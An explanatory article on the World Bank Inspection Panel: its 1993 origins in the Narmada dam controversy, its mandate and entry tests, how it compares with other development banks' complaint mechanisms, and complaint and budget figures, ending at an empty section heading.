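# The World Bank Inspection Panel and complaint mechanisms for people harmed by international institutions

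## Why the World Bank created a complaints panel

The World Bank Inspection Panel is a three-member body that investigates complaints from people who believe a project financed by the World Bank has harmed them or soon will. Its members assess whether the Bank followed its own rules, but do not judge the government that carried out the project. They report to the Bank's directors, who decide what happens next. The directors created the Panel on 22 September 1993, after years of protest over a dam in western India. It was the first body of its kind at an international financial institution, and most large development banks have since copied it. The Panel was reorganised in 2020 and 2025 and still takes and investigates complaints, according to its *About the Inspection Panel*.

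### Lenders, borrowers and everyone else

The World Bank consists of two lenders. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD), in operation since 1946, borrows on the capital markets and lends the money to governments at a mark-up. The International Development Association (IDA), founded in 1960, gives the poorest countries interest-free credits that run for 35 to 40 years and gets much of its money from richer member governments. According to the World Bank's *Getting Results* (1993), a booklet for the public, more than 170 governments owned the Bank at the time, and it lent about $22 billion a year. Most of that went into investment projects such as power stations, roads, irrigation, schools and clinics.

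A government that wants a loan (the borrower) prepares a project with the Bank's staff. Management, meaning the president and the staff, appraises the project, negotiates the loan and supervises the work. The Board's executive directors, who represent the member governments, set policy, approve or reject each loan and oversee the Bank's lending as a whole. But most of what they know about any one project comes from papers that management writes.

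In the 1980s the Bank began to adopt rules, known as safeguards, about the environmental and social side effects of its projects. The first, in 1980, covered the resettlement of displaced people and entitled those who lost their homes to a project to resettlement benefits. The Bank added rules on tribal peoples in 1982 and on the environment in 1984.

Legally, however, safeguards were instructions from the Bank to its own staff. Some were also conditions in the loan agreement, but only the Bank and the borrower signed it. If staff ignored the resettlement policy, people displaced by a reservoir had no contract to enforce. The borrower had one, but it was usually the party moving them out. The displaced people could sue their own government where local courts allowed it, but that did not address the Bank's role.

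Villagers harmed by a World Bank project had no realistic way to sue the Bank. Member governments usually grant an international organisation immunity from suits in national courts, so that no single country can use its courts to control a shared institution. The Bank's founding treaty allows some suits, mainly by people who hold its bonds or do business with it, but only later lawsuits tested whether villagers could sue too.

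### The dam on the Narmada

The Sardar Sarovar dam on the Narmada river was planned to bring water to the dry states of Gujarat and Rajasthan and electricity to Gujarat, Maharashtra and Madhya Pradesh. It was to be 455 feet high, with a main canal 280 miles long. The World Bank's Board approved support for the project in March 1985, and Human Rights Watch (1992) put the loan at $450 million.

World Bank staff had prepared the Sardar Sarovar dam project badly. When they appraised it, they counted 10,700 families who would have to move. The later count was about 41,000, the Bank's evaluation department reported in its *Memorandum to Executive Directors on the Sardar Sarovar Dam and Power Project* (1995). Part of the difference arose because the first count left out adult sons, landless families, and people farming land to which they had no title. India was also supposed to submit an environmental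 plan by December 1985 but did not do so until August 1993.

Medha Patkar and other activists began organising against the dam in 1985. Their movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement), grew into a coalition with allies in Washington, above all the Environmental Defense Fund and the International Rivers Network. Many villagers vowed to drown in their homes rather than leave. Human Rights Watch described an increasingly repressive campaign by the state governments against the protest organisers.

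Barber Conable, then the Bank's president, responded by commissioning the Bank's first independent review of one of its own projects. He chose Bradford Morse, a former US congressman who had run the United Nations Development Programme, to lead it, and Morse took on Thomas Berger, a Canadian human rights lawyer, as deputy. They started work in September 1991. The Bank paid about $945,000 for the review but let Morse's team hire its own consultants, and Multinational Monitor (1992) reported that the team had unimpeded access to Bank files. The team also held meetings in dozens of villages, including some that no Bank official had visited.

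Morse and Berger presented their report on 18 June 1992. They estimated that the projects would affect at least 240,000 people, 100,000 of them in villages that the reservoir would flood and 140,000 along the canal. According to staff notes and press releases in the World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), Berger told reporters that most of the 100,000 would not get the resettlement benefits that the Bank's own standards required, and that in 1985 nobody had made any provision for people displaced by the canal. Morse said, "The problem isn't with the guidelines, but with the failure to observe them." They advised the Bank to "step back" and to have construction halted until the missing studies were done.

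Management's response to this report matters as much to the Panel's origin as the report itself. In September 1992 management sent the Board a paper called *Next Steps*, which accepted many of the criticisms but proposed to continue the project. Morse and Berger were appalled. In a letter to the new president, Lewis Preston, dated 13 October and copied to the executive directors, the Sardar Sarovar Independent Review (1992) accused management of ignoring or misrepresenting its main findings. For example, management had assured the directors that its staff had discussed the disputed calculations of the river's flow "at length" with the review's specialists. Morse and Berger replied that the discussions had consisted of three telephone calls, and that by the end of the last one the Bank's staff member still lacked the daily flow data he needed to check the calculations.

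Later that month, the Board backed management and endorsed an Indian action plan with benchmarks to meet by 31 March 1993. Management undertook to suspend payments if India missed them. On 29 March, India asked the Bank to cancel the remaining $181.5 million of the $200 million loan. It had already spent the entire IDA credit for the dam. Formally, the borrower ended the loan, although accounts of the affair often say the Bank withdrew, as the Bretton Woods Project's *Controversial Sardar Sarovar Project dam set to displace thousands* (2017) does. India kept building, and as that title suggests, people were still facing displacement 24 years later.

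In 1995 the Bank's evaluators conceded Morse's central point, that staff had followed neither the resettlement rules nor the environmental one. They thought that following these rules could have avoided much of the unrest, delay and expense. Yet they also considered the dam basically a good idea, thought its economic return would probably exceed 10 per cent, and rated the outcome "marginally satisfactory". Even people who supported the dam therefore had reason to want someone to check whether staff were following the rules.

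### A bank that counted its loans

Management might have dismissed Narmada as one bad project if a second inquiry had not been under way at the same time. Preston had asked Willi Wapenhans, a vice president near retirement, to assess how well the Bank's projects were doing. In a memo to the Board's audit committee, preserved in the World Bank's *Portfolio Management Task Force* (1992) file, Preston dated this inquiry to February 1992, four months before Morse reported. The Panel's anniversary history, World Bank Inspection Panel (2018), says he ordered it in response to Morse's findings, which seems to be wrong. The two investigations therefore began with different concerns, one about evicted villagers and the other about returns on investment, which makes it more telling that both described staff who got loans approved and then paid too little attention.

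Wapenhans reported that staff had rated 11 per cent of ongoing projects as having major problems in 1981, and 20 per cent in 1991. Among completed projects, the share that evaluators judged satisfactory fell from 85 to 63 per cent over the same decade. The world economy caused some of this decline. In a study of 1,715 projects, the task force found that each percentage-point rise in international interest rates lowered the likelihood of success by two points. But Wapenhans also blamed what became known as the "approval culture", in which staff advanced by getting new loans through the Board. "The Bank's record is presently measured in commitments and not in developmental achievements!" he wrote to Preston. A typical project received 12 staff-weeks of supervision a year, only four of them in the field.

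None of this amounted to a call for a complaints body. Wapenhans wrote that there was "no cause for alarm", and the Independent Evaluation Group's *How the Wapenhans report came to change the World Bank* credits the inquiry with new ways of rating and managing projects. In response to the inquiry, Preston even wanted to overhaul the Bank's "overly prescriptive" Operational Directives so that staff could use more judgement, although these were among the rules that campaigners wanted someone to enforce. He also told the directors, politely, that the emphasis on lending was rooted as deeply in their own views as in those of the staff. If he was right, a complaints body that answered only to the Board would answer to people who shared the emphasis on lending it was meant to correct.

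### The money for IDA

On the day Morse reported, campaigners at the Environmental Defense Fund and the International Rivers Network called for a permanent, independent appeals body to hear complaints from people directly affected by Bank projects. Lori Udall, a lawyer at the Environmental Defense Fund, wanted it to have access to Bank documents and estimated that it would cost about $5 million a year.

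IDA's need for donor money gave the Bank's critics leverage. The IBRD can sell bonds, but IDA depends on donor governments to refill it every few years. In the United States, that takes a vote in Congress. The United States was the Bank's largest shareholder and contributed about $1 billion a year, according to the Los Angeles Times article *World Bank Reports Sour Projects* (April 1993). Congress had used this position before, in a 1989 law championed by Nancy Pelosi that gave affected people far better access to information about projects, according to testimony to a House subcommittee by Schwarz (2019).

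In 1993 Barney Frank chaired the House subcommittee that had to authorise the next American contribution to IDA. He held hearings where people from project areas testified, and the subcommittee threatened to block the money unless the Bank set up an accountability mechanism. In June Senator Patrick Leahy wrote to the Bank's president, Lewis Preston, asking for a permanent independent commission. On the House floor, John Kasich and Chris Shays proposed withholding funds from the Bank and lost by about six votes. Kasich said a year later, at the hearing published as the House Banking Committee's *World Bank Disclosure Policy and Inspection Panel* (1995), that former Bank employees had told the two congressmen nothing else would get the Bank's attention. He thought the narrow defeat allowed the US Treasury to tell the Bank that Congress was serious.

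Politicians have an interest in telling the story this way. At the same hearing, Doug Bereuter, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that Congress had done more than anyone else on earth to reform the development banks, and acknowledged that this was self-congratulation. The dates partly support him. The document index in American University Washington College of Law's *World Bank Inspection Panel creation up to 1993* shows that Leahy's letter, rival drafts and Board meetings followed one another from June to September. It also lists a news article from 25 September, three days after the Board's vote, about a House panel cutting the contribution to the Bank to put "heat" on it. Congress did not pass the act covering the IDA money until November.

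### What the directors agreed to

At the start of 1993, there was no agreement on what form the new body should take. Four executive directors proposed an in-house inspection unit in February, and Bank staff argued that it should be ad hoc, not permanent. Daniel Bradlow, a law professor at American University, proposed an ombudsman who would review projects and make non-binding recommendations. The environmental groups wanted an independent appeals commission. The directors first discussed the question together on 9 July. They agreed that they needed some kind of body, but some feared that it would interfere with the Board or management, or attract a large number of expensive complaints. Ibrahim Shihata, the Bank's general counsel, offered to limit those risks with precise rules of procedure.

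Later drafts restricted who could complain. One director warned of frivolous complaints from individuals, so the drafters required at least two complainants. On 21 September, the day before the vote, the directors added that complaints had to come from the borrower's territory, which stopped outside organisations from filing without local people. They also removed "independent" from the Panel's title, though the word remains in the first sentence of the text.

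Under the final resolution, World Bank (1993), the president nominates three members of different nationalities and the Board appoints them for a single term, normally five years. Anyone who has worked for the World Bank Group must wait two years before serving, and members can never take a job there afterwards. Only the Board can dismiss a member, and only for cause. These rules protect members from the staff whose work they examine more than they protect them from the Board.

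Complainants must show that Bank staff failed to follow an operational policy or procedure in designing, appraising or implementing a project. They must also show that this failure led to an act or omission by the Bank that has materially harmed their rights or interests, or threatens to. A failure to hold the borrower to its promises counts, but the borrower's own conduct does not if the Bank had no part in it. A family on the Narmada could have complained that staff accepted a resettlement plan that fell short of the Bank's rules, but not simply that officials in Madhya Pradesh had treated it badly. This limit spared the Bank from having to judge its own member governments.

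Panel members may question staff and read the Bank's records, but under the resolution they can only recommend an investigation, and the Board decides whether to open one. They need the borrowing government's consent to carry out inspections on its territory. Their report goes to the Board and the president, management has six weeks to reply with its own recommendations, and the Board decides what to do. The Bank must then publish the report and management's reply within two weeks. This was a real concession, because the Bank had kept most of its project papers private.

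The directors gave the Panel no powers beyond making findings and drawing publicity to them. It cannot stop a project or suspend a loan. It also cannot award compensation, which the resolution does not mention, and its conclusions do not bind the Bank or the borrower. The directors left themselves a chance to reverse course by providing for a review of the whole arrangement after two years.

### Whose instrument?

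People who took part have given different accounts of the Panel's purpose. One is that it was a tool for the Board. The resolution fits this account well, since it lets the Board order an investigation at any time and lets a single director request one in serious cases. The history of the Narmada project fits too. Directors raised concerns about the project in 1985, and management promised to keep them informed about its social and environmental effects, but seven years later two outsiders had to write to tell them that management's summary was misleading. Ernst-Günther Bröder, the Panel's first chairman, seems to have seen its role this way. According to World Bank Inspection Panel (2018), he told the campaigning lawyer David Hunter at a reception in 1994 that the new institution would make the Board "operate better". But the directors had the outsiders' warning in October 1992 and still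 backed management, so better information can only have been part of what they lacked.

Others remember the Panel as a concession to protest. Eveline Herfkens, then the Dutch executive director, recalled in the World Bank Inspection Panel's history that Narmada had left the Bank "no way to avoid" creating it. Protest probably best explains why the Panel was created in 1993 and not ten years later. It explains the Panel's design less well, because the campaigners had asked for an appeals commission outside the Bank's hierarchy and the late changes mostly went against them. They complained at the time that the Panel's narrow mandate and its place inside the Bank would limit its independence. Hunter nevertheless thought it "totally radical" that local people could now bypass their governments and ask for an independent review.

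The remaining explanation concerns legitimacy. An institution largely beyond the reach of the courts has to give people some other reason to accept its power. Global Issues' *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints* (2026) presents the Panel's creation as a show of support for the rule of law and for people's right to take part in decisions that affect their lives. At the 1994 hearing, Frank said that American support for funding the Bank would not last without independent review and open information. A sceptic could conclude from the same facts that a hearing without a remedy is an easy way to keep the Bank funded. The resolution alone cannot settle which view is right, because it leaves the Board to decide what happens after a finding.

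Shihata, who did more than anyone to shape the text, warned in a 1994 book that people would press the Panel to exceed its limits. Some would hope to use it to change the Bank drastically, and others would be disappointed when it did not.

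## How the model spread, and how many complaints it handles

The Inter-American Development Bank set up an investigation mechanism in 1994, and the Asian Development Bank followed in 1995. Each kept a list of outside experts and called on some of them when a complaint needed investigating, whereas the Panel had standing members. Both banks copied the Panel's central task of checking whether staff had followed the bank's own rules. A finding that staff broke a rule does not by itself repair the harm, such as a polluted river or a lost field, and many of the changes that later institutions made to the model were attempts to deal with this.

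### From one panel to many offices

The biggest change came from inside the World Bank Group. The Panel had no authority over IFC, which lends to companies and buys shares in them, or over MIGA, which insures investors against political risk. The Group considered a mechanism for both public and private projects when it created the Panel, and again from 1996 to 1998, according to the World Bank Group Task Force's *Draft Report for Public Consultation* (2026). Two outside experts wrote that report after the Group's boards hired them to advise on merging the Group's mechanisms. The second round of talks ended in 1999 with a separate office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO). Civil society groups had been calling for one, according to CAO's anniversary report (2025).

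Like the Panel, CAO could investigate, but it could also mediate between complainants and the company, and advise IFC and MIGA on what its cases had in common. Its first case, in 2000, followed a mercury spill connected with the Yanacocha gold mine in Peru. CAO ran talks between the mining company and local people and set up a programme in which residents helped monitor the water. An investigation of IFC's paperwork could have established whether staff had been careless, but it would not have answered residents' questions about the water.

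Other banks then built mediation into their own complaint offices. In 2003 the Asian Development Bank replaced its first mechanism with two units, a facilitator who tries to solve the problem and a panel that reviews compliance. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development approved a mechanism with both functions the same year, and the African Development Bank did so in 2004. In 2010 the Inter-American Development Bank replaced its 1994 arrangement with an office known by its Spanish initials, MICI. The World Bank's own Dispute Resolution Service for public-sector projects has operated only since 2021.

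The European Investment Bank, owned by the EU's member states, added an outside check. Under a 2008 agreement, people dissatisfied with how the bank's complaints office has treated them can go to the European Ombudsman. World Bank complainants have no comparable outside reviewer.

National lenders have copied the model too. The development finance companies DEG (Germany), FMO (the Netherlands) and Proparco (France) share one panel of experts, which revised its policy effective March 2026, according to the Independent Complaints Mechanism's *ICM Annual Report 2025* (2026).

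Two of the institutions that adopted the model are not banks. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries, has an Independent Redress Mechanism, as its 2011 founding instrument required. This office hears complaints from affected people and also hears from governments whose funding proposals the Fund has rejected. The UN Development Programme, which mostly gives grants and technical help, has had a compliance unit and a separate dispute service since 2015. Both bodies pay for projects in identifiable places under written environmental and social rules, so a complainant can point to the project and the rule. Neither case therefore shows how the model would work for a body that only sets standards for others.

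On 8 June 2026, the World Bank Group's boards approved the merger of its three mechanisms, the Panel, the Dispute Resolution Service and CAO, into one office that will investigate, mediate and advise under a single head (World Bank, 2026). This design is closer to CAO's than to the Panel's. The boards approved the merger before anyone had written the policy that will govern the office, which Bretton Woods Project criticised in *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026). The three mechanisms continue under their existing rules until the new office is ready.

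### Why other institutions copied it

American pressure is the usual explanation for the early adopters, and the circumstances are consistent with it. The United States is the largest single shareholder of the Inter-American bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, and it ties with Japan for first place at the Asian bank. Congress, which had just used its vote on IDA funding to get the Panel, also votes on contributions to the Inter-American and Asian banks' funds for poorer countries. But the United States has no stake in the European Investment Bank or Germany's DEG, so American votes cannot explain every case.

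Campaigners pressed all of these institutions, and each new office gave them a precedent to cite to the next one. The banks also had their own reasons to agree. According to the World Bank Group Task Force, these mechanisms help protect the Bank's reputation and support its legal immunities. The second benefit probably matters a good deal to a bank's lawyers, because a bank that asks a court to dismiss a villager's lawsuit is in a better position if it can say that the villager can complain elsewhere.

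By the 2020s the banks were comparing themselves with each other. The boards told the Task Force to find a model that would make the World Bank Group "the industry leader" in accountability. The Task Force compared the Group's rules with those of four other development banks and found that the Panel, the first such complaint mechanism, had fallen behind most of the others on several points.

People also carry practices from one office to another. The mechanisms formed a network, IAMnet, which scheduled its 23rd annual meeting for October 2026 in Bangkok, according to *Integration*, an issue of the World Bank mechanisms' newsletter, Accountability Matters. In fiscal 2025 the Inspection Panel held a joint workshop with its counterpart at the Asian Development Bank and met with other offices in London to discuss how to manage and publish case data. Consultants also move between offices. David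 Fairman, a mediator and one of the Task Force's two members, had previously worked on the mechanisms of the European Investment Bank, the Green Climate Fund and the UN Development Programme, according to a biography in World Bank (2025).

Complaint mechanisms find it harder to handle a case together than to share advice. The World Bank, IFC and the African Development Bank financed the Nachtigal dam in Cameroon, and when people complained about it, three mechanisms jointly ran a mediation, each under its own rules. The Task Force found that this took a lot of coordination, and it knew of no other joint mediation by the World Bank Group's offices since 2021.

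### How many people complain

By May 2026, the Panel had received 186 complaints about projects in 56 countries, according to Global Issues. Africa accounted for 52 of them. The complaints typically allege that the Bank failed to consult people, assess a project's environmental and social effects, or follow its rules on resettlement. The Panel has received fewer than six complaints a year on average since 1994, and there is no sign of a recent surge. In fiscal 2025 it processed eight new complaints and registered six, according to the Inspection Panel's *Agility and Resilience During Change*.

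CAO is busier, having handled more than 235 cases in over 60 countries since 1999, not counting complaints it rejected at the start. In fiscal 2025 it received 45 new complaints, nearly twice as many as the year before. By the end of the year it had ruled on 39 of them and accepted 12. Of those 39, 24 concerned projects that people had already complained about, so the increase doesn't show that twice as many projects were in trouble. CAO has received 17 complaints about the Benban solar park in Egypt, mostly from workers. It has received the most complaints about the Baku-Tbilisi-Ceyhan oil pipeline, with 33 between 2004 and 2011.

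Nobody keeps an official count of complaints across all the mechanisms. The best substitute is a database run by Accountability Counsel, an American legal charity that helps communities file complaints. It now holds more than 2,300 complaints, according to the charity's *Complaint Dashboard*. But the database's growth is a poor guide to how many new complaints are filed. It began in 2017 with 956 complaints to 13 mechanisms, and six years later it held more than 1,800, to 17 mechanisms (Araabi 2023, *Why Can't We Compare Complaints?*). Yet only 309 complaints were filed from January 2020 to the end of 2022, or about 100 a year (Araabi 2023, *A New Decade of Complaints*). That leaves some 540 to account for between the database's launch and the end of 2019. People may have filed complaints at a faster rate before the pandemic, but much of that increase probably came from researchers later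 adding old complaints and more mechanisms.

The totals also depend on what counts as a complaint. *Charting the path of every single complaint* (Tsutsui, 2024) used a dataset of 1,803 complaints to 18 mechanisms from 1994 to 2023, of which 159 were still active. A later study from the same organisation, *Accountability in action or inaction?* (2025), analysed 2,270 complaints to 16 mechanisms up to the end of 2022. It counted almost 500 more complaints despite covering fewer mechanisms and a slightly shorter period. Araabi blames some of the general difficulty on the mechanisms, which publish different amounts of information and have no common vocabulary for describing a case.

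The broad trends are more reliable than the totals. Complaints have grown fairly steadily since about 2004, as new offices opened, according to Accountability Counsel's *The State of Complaints*. In Latin America and the Caribbean they rose sharply around 2010, the year MICI opened. This suggests that the number of complaints depends at least partly on whether people have an office to complain to, so a low number in a region does not necessarily mean that projects there do no harm. Accountability Counsel (2016) reviewed 21 years of complaints to 12 offices and found that infrastructure was the leading source in every region. At CAO, complainants most often object to how a company assessed and managed its environmental and social risks.

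### What the offices cost

The Task Force collected data on budgets, staff numbers and open cases from the World Bank Group's mechanisms and four others. The budgets are for fiscal 2026. A case is "in monitoring" when the investigation or mediation has finished and the office is checking whether the parties keep their promises.

| Mechanism | Budget (US$ million) | Full-time staff | Open cases | Of which in monitoring |
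|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel (World Bank) | 5.36 | 10, plus 2 shared | 10 | not given |
| Dispute Resolution Service (World Bank) | 4.83 | 9, plus the same 2 | 4 | 2 |
| CAO (IFC and MIGA) | 15.15 | 43 | 46 | 18 |
| Asian Development Bank | 3.9 | 9 | 24 | not given |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 4.4 | 14 | 22 | 17 |
| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development | 3.3 | 15 | 31 | 9 |
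| African Development Bank | 0.9 | 10 | 24 | 12 |

The Panel's budget is close to the $5 million a year that Lori Udall predicted in 1992, when a dollar bought about twice as much. Dividing each budget by the number of open cases gives about $536,000 per case for the Panel, $329,000 for CAO, $200,000 for the Inter-American bank and less than $40,000 for the African one. The Task Force does think the other banks spend somewhat less per case than the World Bank, but it rightly warns against relying on this simple division.

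Monitoring an agreement usually takes less work than investigating a dam, though the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development says its own monitoring takes nearly as much effort as the earlier stages. Excluding cases in monitoring, the Inter-American bank has only five open cases, and its cost per case rises to $880,000, well above the Panel's. The true figure must lie between this and the figure that includes them, since monitoring takes some work.

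The offices also do different work. CAO's budget pays for an advisory team as well as for cases, while the Asian bank's facilitator settles some complaints by a quicker route than full mediation. The World Bank Group's offices work all over the world, so they probably spend more on travel and interpreters than those of regional banks. Accounting differs too. The African bank's office has $0.9 million for ten staff, or $90,000 each even if it spends nothing on travel or experts, which suggests that some of its costs appear in another budget. Offices can also spend less than their budgets, as the Panel did by an average of 10 to 15 per cent between fiscal 2022 and 2025.

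Counting open cases on a single date can also mislead. An office that finishes its investigations quickly will have few open cases and look expensive, while one with a backlog will look efficient. Comparing the cost of completed cases of a similar kind would be better, but the mechanisms have no agreed way of calculating that cost.

### The complaints that go to management

Most people who complain to the World Bank go to the Grievance Redress Service, which management runs, rather than to the Panel. The service processed an average of 302 complaints a year over three recent fiscal years, according to the World Bank's *Grievance Redress Service*. The Panel has received fewer than that in its entire history. The service seems to be slightly older than the 2016 start date the Task Force gives, since its annual reports begin with fiscal 2015. The World Bank's *Grievance Redress Service (GRS)*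 report for fiscal 2024 shows that the most common subjects are land, resettlement and compensation, followed by community health and safety.

The service passes a complaint to the people responsible for the project and tries to get the problem solved. It does not investigate whether the Bank broke its rules. It may well be the better route for a family waiting for overdue compensation, but it is a less obvious choice for someone whose complaint is about the Bank's own staff.

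In 2021 IFC created a team to respond to grievances, and in 2025 it opened a channel for direct complaints. MIGA has opened one too. In 2026 the World Bank Group began combining all these services within its environmental and social risk department. Under this arrangement, the team that receives complaints to management will also advise management on how to answer complaints made to the independent mechanisms.

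John Kellenberg, who managed the Grievance Redress Service, said in the World Bank's *Grievance Redress Service Marks 9 Years of Commitment to Accountability* (2024) that its record demonstrated effectiveness and trust. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the service's public register of active cases gives little more than each project's name and the date the complaint arrived, although its annual reports add some detail about outcomes. The World Bank Group Task Force wanted the service to publish more about its cases and to find out whether complainants were satisfied.

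Panel members have told the Task Force that if people no longer had to approach management first, the Panel could be flooded with complaints that the Grievance Redress Service now handles. The Task Force disagrees, and takes the service's hundreds of cases as a sign that people are willing to work with management. Its own interviews weaken that inference, because people who had complained to the Panel about a road in Bolivia and a coastal project in Togo generally did not understand how the service differed from the independent mechanisms. If that is common, many of the service's 302 complainants a year may not have known they had a choice.

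## Who can complain, and what stands in the way

People who know about the Panel and would rather complain to it than to Bank management still have to show that it can take their case. Under the resolution now in force (World Bank 2025), the Panel checks each complaint against a set of eligibility tests and tells the Board whether it recommends an investigation. If it does, the directors must authorise one without judging the merits of the complaint, but they may still discuss whether it passed the tests. A director who doesn't want an investigation therefore has good reason to interpret the tests strictly.

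### The Panel's tests

A complaint must come from at least two people who share an interest or concern and are in the borrower's territory. The minimum of two is meant to deter frivolous complaints, but it also prevents a farmer from complaining if no one else loses a field to a new road. Where complaining is dangerous, it can be hard to find a second person willing to join.

People can file a complaint as soon as management is considering a project, when its design is easiest to change. For projects approved since 8 September 2020, the deadline is 15 months after the loan's closing date, when the Bank stops paying out money. For older projects, it is the closing date or the point at which the Bank has paid out 95 per cent of the loan. Devex's *World Bank finally approves Inspection Panel reforms after 2-year standoff* reported the extra months as a significant gain for communities. The argument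 for a deadline is that the Bank has less influence over a borrower that already has its money.

Harm that develops slowly may not appear until after the deadline for complaints. The Bank's main grant for the Rogun dam in Tajikistan is due to close in June 2029, according to Inspection Panel (2025), so the deadline for complaints about it would be September 2030. Complainants downstream say the reservoir will take 13 to 16 years to fill. A planned second grant would give them longer to complain, but only because the dam is so expensive that the Bank is paying in stages.

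The harm must be material, and the Panel measures it against what would have happened without the project. By this standard, a family that never received a promised well has not been harmed if the project left it no worse off. This keeps the Panel from having to judge every unmet expectation, but it also excludes people whom a project was supposed to help and did not.

As in 1993, complainants must also connect the harm to an act or omission by the Bank that broke its operational policies. The Bank's guidance notes and good practice notes don't count as policies for this purpose, and complaints about procurement go to staff instead. The test is hard for people who know what happened to their land but not what Bank staff were supposed to do about it. The resolution still requires complainants to allege a breach, although the Panel says it does not enforce this requirement, according to the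 World Bank Group Task Force.

Before filing a complaint, people must raise the problem with Bank management and find its response inadequate. This gives staff a chance to fix things quickly. The resolution makes no exception for people who are afraid that their names will get back to their government, or who don't know whom to write to at the Bank. People also can't bring back a matter on which the Panel has already made a recommendation, unless they have new evidence or circumstances have changed.

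A local representative can file for the complainants with written proof of authority. A foreign representative can do so only if the complainants say they cannot find anyone suitable locally and the Board agrees. The rule makes it harder for a campaign group in Washington to speak for villagers who have not asked it to. It is hardest on people in countries where local groups are afraid to help, because the Board deciding on the exception includes a director who represents their own government.

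The resolution is inconsistent about how much complainants must prove. In one paragraph they have to "demonstrate" that a failure by the Bank affected them, while in another the Board checks only that the complaint "does assert in substance" a serious violation. The rule on contacting management is also inconsistent. These inconsistencies probably result from revisions to the text. According to the Inspection Panel's *Operating Procedures* (2025), in 2020 the directors merged the 1993 resolution with the results of two later reviews, and much of that text seems to have carried over. The Panel can cite the resolution to support leniency, and management can cite it to support objections. In one recent case, which the Task Force does not name, management objected that complainants had not contacted it within the required time, and the dispute reached the Board.

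### Stricter than its imitators

The Task Force compared the entry rules of six mechanisms. The year after each name is that of its current rules.

| Mechanism | Minimum number of complainants | Prior contact with management | What complainants must allege | Foreign representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection Panel (2025) | 2 | Required | Harm, and an act or omission by the Bank | Board must agree |
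| CAO (2021) | 1, with limits on labour complaints | Describe any, or say why there was none | Harm | No special approval |
| Asian Development Bank (2012) | 2 | Required; otherwise the complaint goes to staff | Harm, plus a breach of rules if they want an investigation | Mechanism must agree |
| Inter-American Development Bank (2015) | 2 | Describe it, or explain why it was not possible | Harm potentially linked to a breach | No special approval |
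| European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (2019) | 1 | Describe it, or explain why it was not possible | Harm | No special approval |
| African Development Bank (2021) | 1 | Describe it, or explain why it was not possible | Harm | No special approval |

At the European and African banks, complainants who have no good reason for bypassing management may still have their complaints accepted eventually. The complaints office can suspend a complaint and send it to management for 45 days. CAO accepts a complaint about working conditions from a single person only if the problem could be systemic.

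The Panel does better on timing in some respects. CAO can't take a complaint until the board has approved the investment, and once IFC has left a project, people have 15 months to file and must have a compelling reason for not filing earlier. *Key Standards to Preserve Under an Integration*, by the Bank Information Center, a Washington campaign group, calls the Panel's time limits more lenient for these reasons, but urges the World Bank Group to adopt at least CAO's standards on the other tests. However, IFC can remain a lender or shareholder for years after it has paid out its money, so CAO's period can end much later than the Panel's. When the Bank and IFC planned to finance a hydropower project in Bhutan together, the Board put the Panel in charge of complaints and gave people CAO's longer period to file, but said this set no precedent.

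The Task Force recommended that an allegation of environmental or social harm from an active project be enough to pass the entry test. It sees the test as a way to sort complaints by checking that the institution is financing the project and that the office handles that kind of problem. The office can consider later whether staff broke a rule. The Task Force also thought it made little sense for people near two similar dams to face different tests because the World Bank had financed one and IFC the other.

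It proposed that complainants should either have tried in good faith to contact management or explain why they had not, for example because they feared retaliation. The office could then send the complaint to management, if the complainants agreed, or accept it and tell management why.

Panel members resisted this, telling the Task Force that the Panel is a "last resort" and that people should exhaust the alternatives first. The Task Force replied that complainants can already leave other complaint procedures whenever they like, so they don't really have to exhaust them. Most comparable banks have also stopped treating investigation as a last resort, though the Asian bank is a partial exception.

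The Panel also worries that it would be flooded with complaints that now go to management. That depends on how many people would switch. If one in ten of the roughly 300 people a year who use the Grievance Redress Service went to the Panel instead, it would have about 38 new complaints a year, compared with eight in fiscal 2025. That would be a much heavier workload for an office with ten staff, though still fewer complaints than the 45 that CAO received in the same year under easier rules. The Task Force expected only a "somewhat higher" number of accepted complaints and thought easier access was worth the increase. That seems right, provided the Board will pay for more staff.

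An outside review recommended simpler entry tests in 2024, but the Board left them out of the 2025 resolution. The merger of the three mechanisms may not introduce them either. The World Bank has promised that the new office's policy will follow a principle of "non-regression", meaning that it will not weaken existing protections. But the Task Force pointed out that keeping the two-person minimum for public projects would satisfy that principle. Keeping the Board's say over foreign representatives would also satisfy it.

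### Finding the office and daring to use it

Most people near a World Bank project probably never reach the entry tests. The Task Force found that neither the Bank's borrowers nor IFC's and MIGA's clients have to tell these people that the complaint mechanisms exist. They may not even know that the World Bank Group is involved, because they see only a ministry, a contractor or a local company. Those who suspect it and search online for how to complain can get different answers depending on how they word the search.

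The Task Force proposed a single web portal for complaints to all the offices, which would help people who now have to choose between them. It would do much less for people who can't read well or don't have a computer, whom the Task Force also identified as facing serious difficulties. Requiring borrowers to publicise the mechanism at the project site, in the local language, would reach more of them, but it would also make borrowers responsible for advertising a way to complain about their own projects.

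Language can prevent people from making a good case even after they have found the right office. The Rogun complainants said the dam's environmental and social assessment was not available in Uzbek, Karakalpak or Turkmen, the languages people speak downstream. According to the Inspection Panel, management offered to have a non-technical summary translated. But people who can't read the full assessment will find it hard to explain what is wrong with it, which is more or less what they must do to meet the test of an act or omission by the Bank.

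*Accountability in action or inaction?* gives the broadest evidence on what happens to people who file. It counts complaints and draws on 45 interviews about roughly 25 of them. The obstacles included language, cost and poor access to information, and many communities faced retaliation. The interviews can't establish how common retaliation is. They also leave out people who were too frightened to file, so a count of threats against complainants would understate the problem.

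The Panel issued guidelines on retaliation in 2016. *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank*, an opinion piece in Devex, says it was the first mechanism to do so. The guidelines cover how to identify risks to complainants, take precautions and respond if someone retaliates. Other mechanisms later issued their own. The Panel also keeps complainants' names confidential if they ask. But officials in a small village may easily guess who complained, and the Panel has no power to protect anyone from the police.

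CAO can also open a case without a complaint if potential complainants risk reprisals, if the harm may be severe or if the problem may be systemic. The African bank's office has a similar power, but the Panel does not. According to the Task Force, CAO has used this power only eight times since 2008, in about 6 per cent of its compliance cases. One of those cases, opened in 2020, concerned sexual abuse of children at schools in Kenya run by Bridge International Academies, in which IFC had invested. A standard complaint procedure would probably not have worked well for those victims.

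### Help from campaign groups

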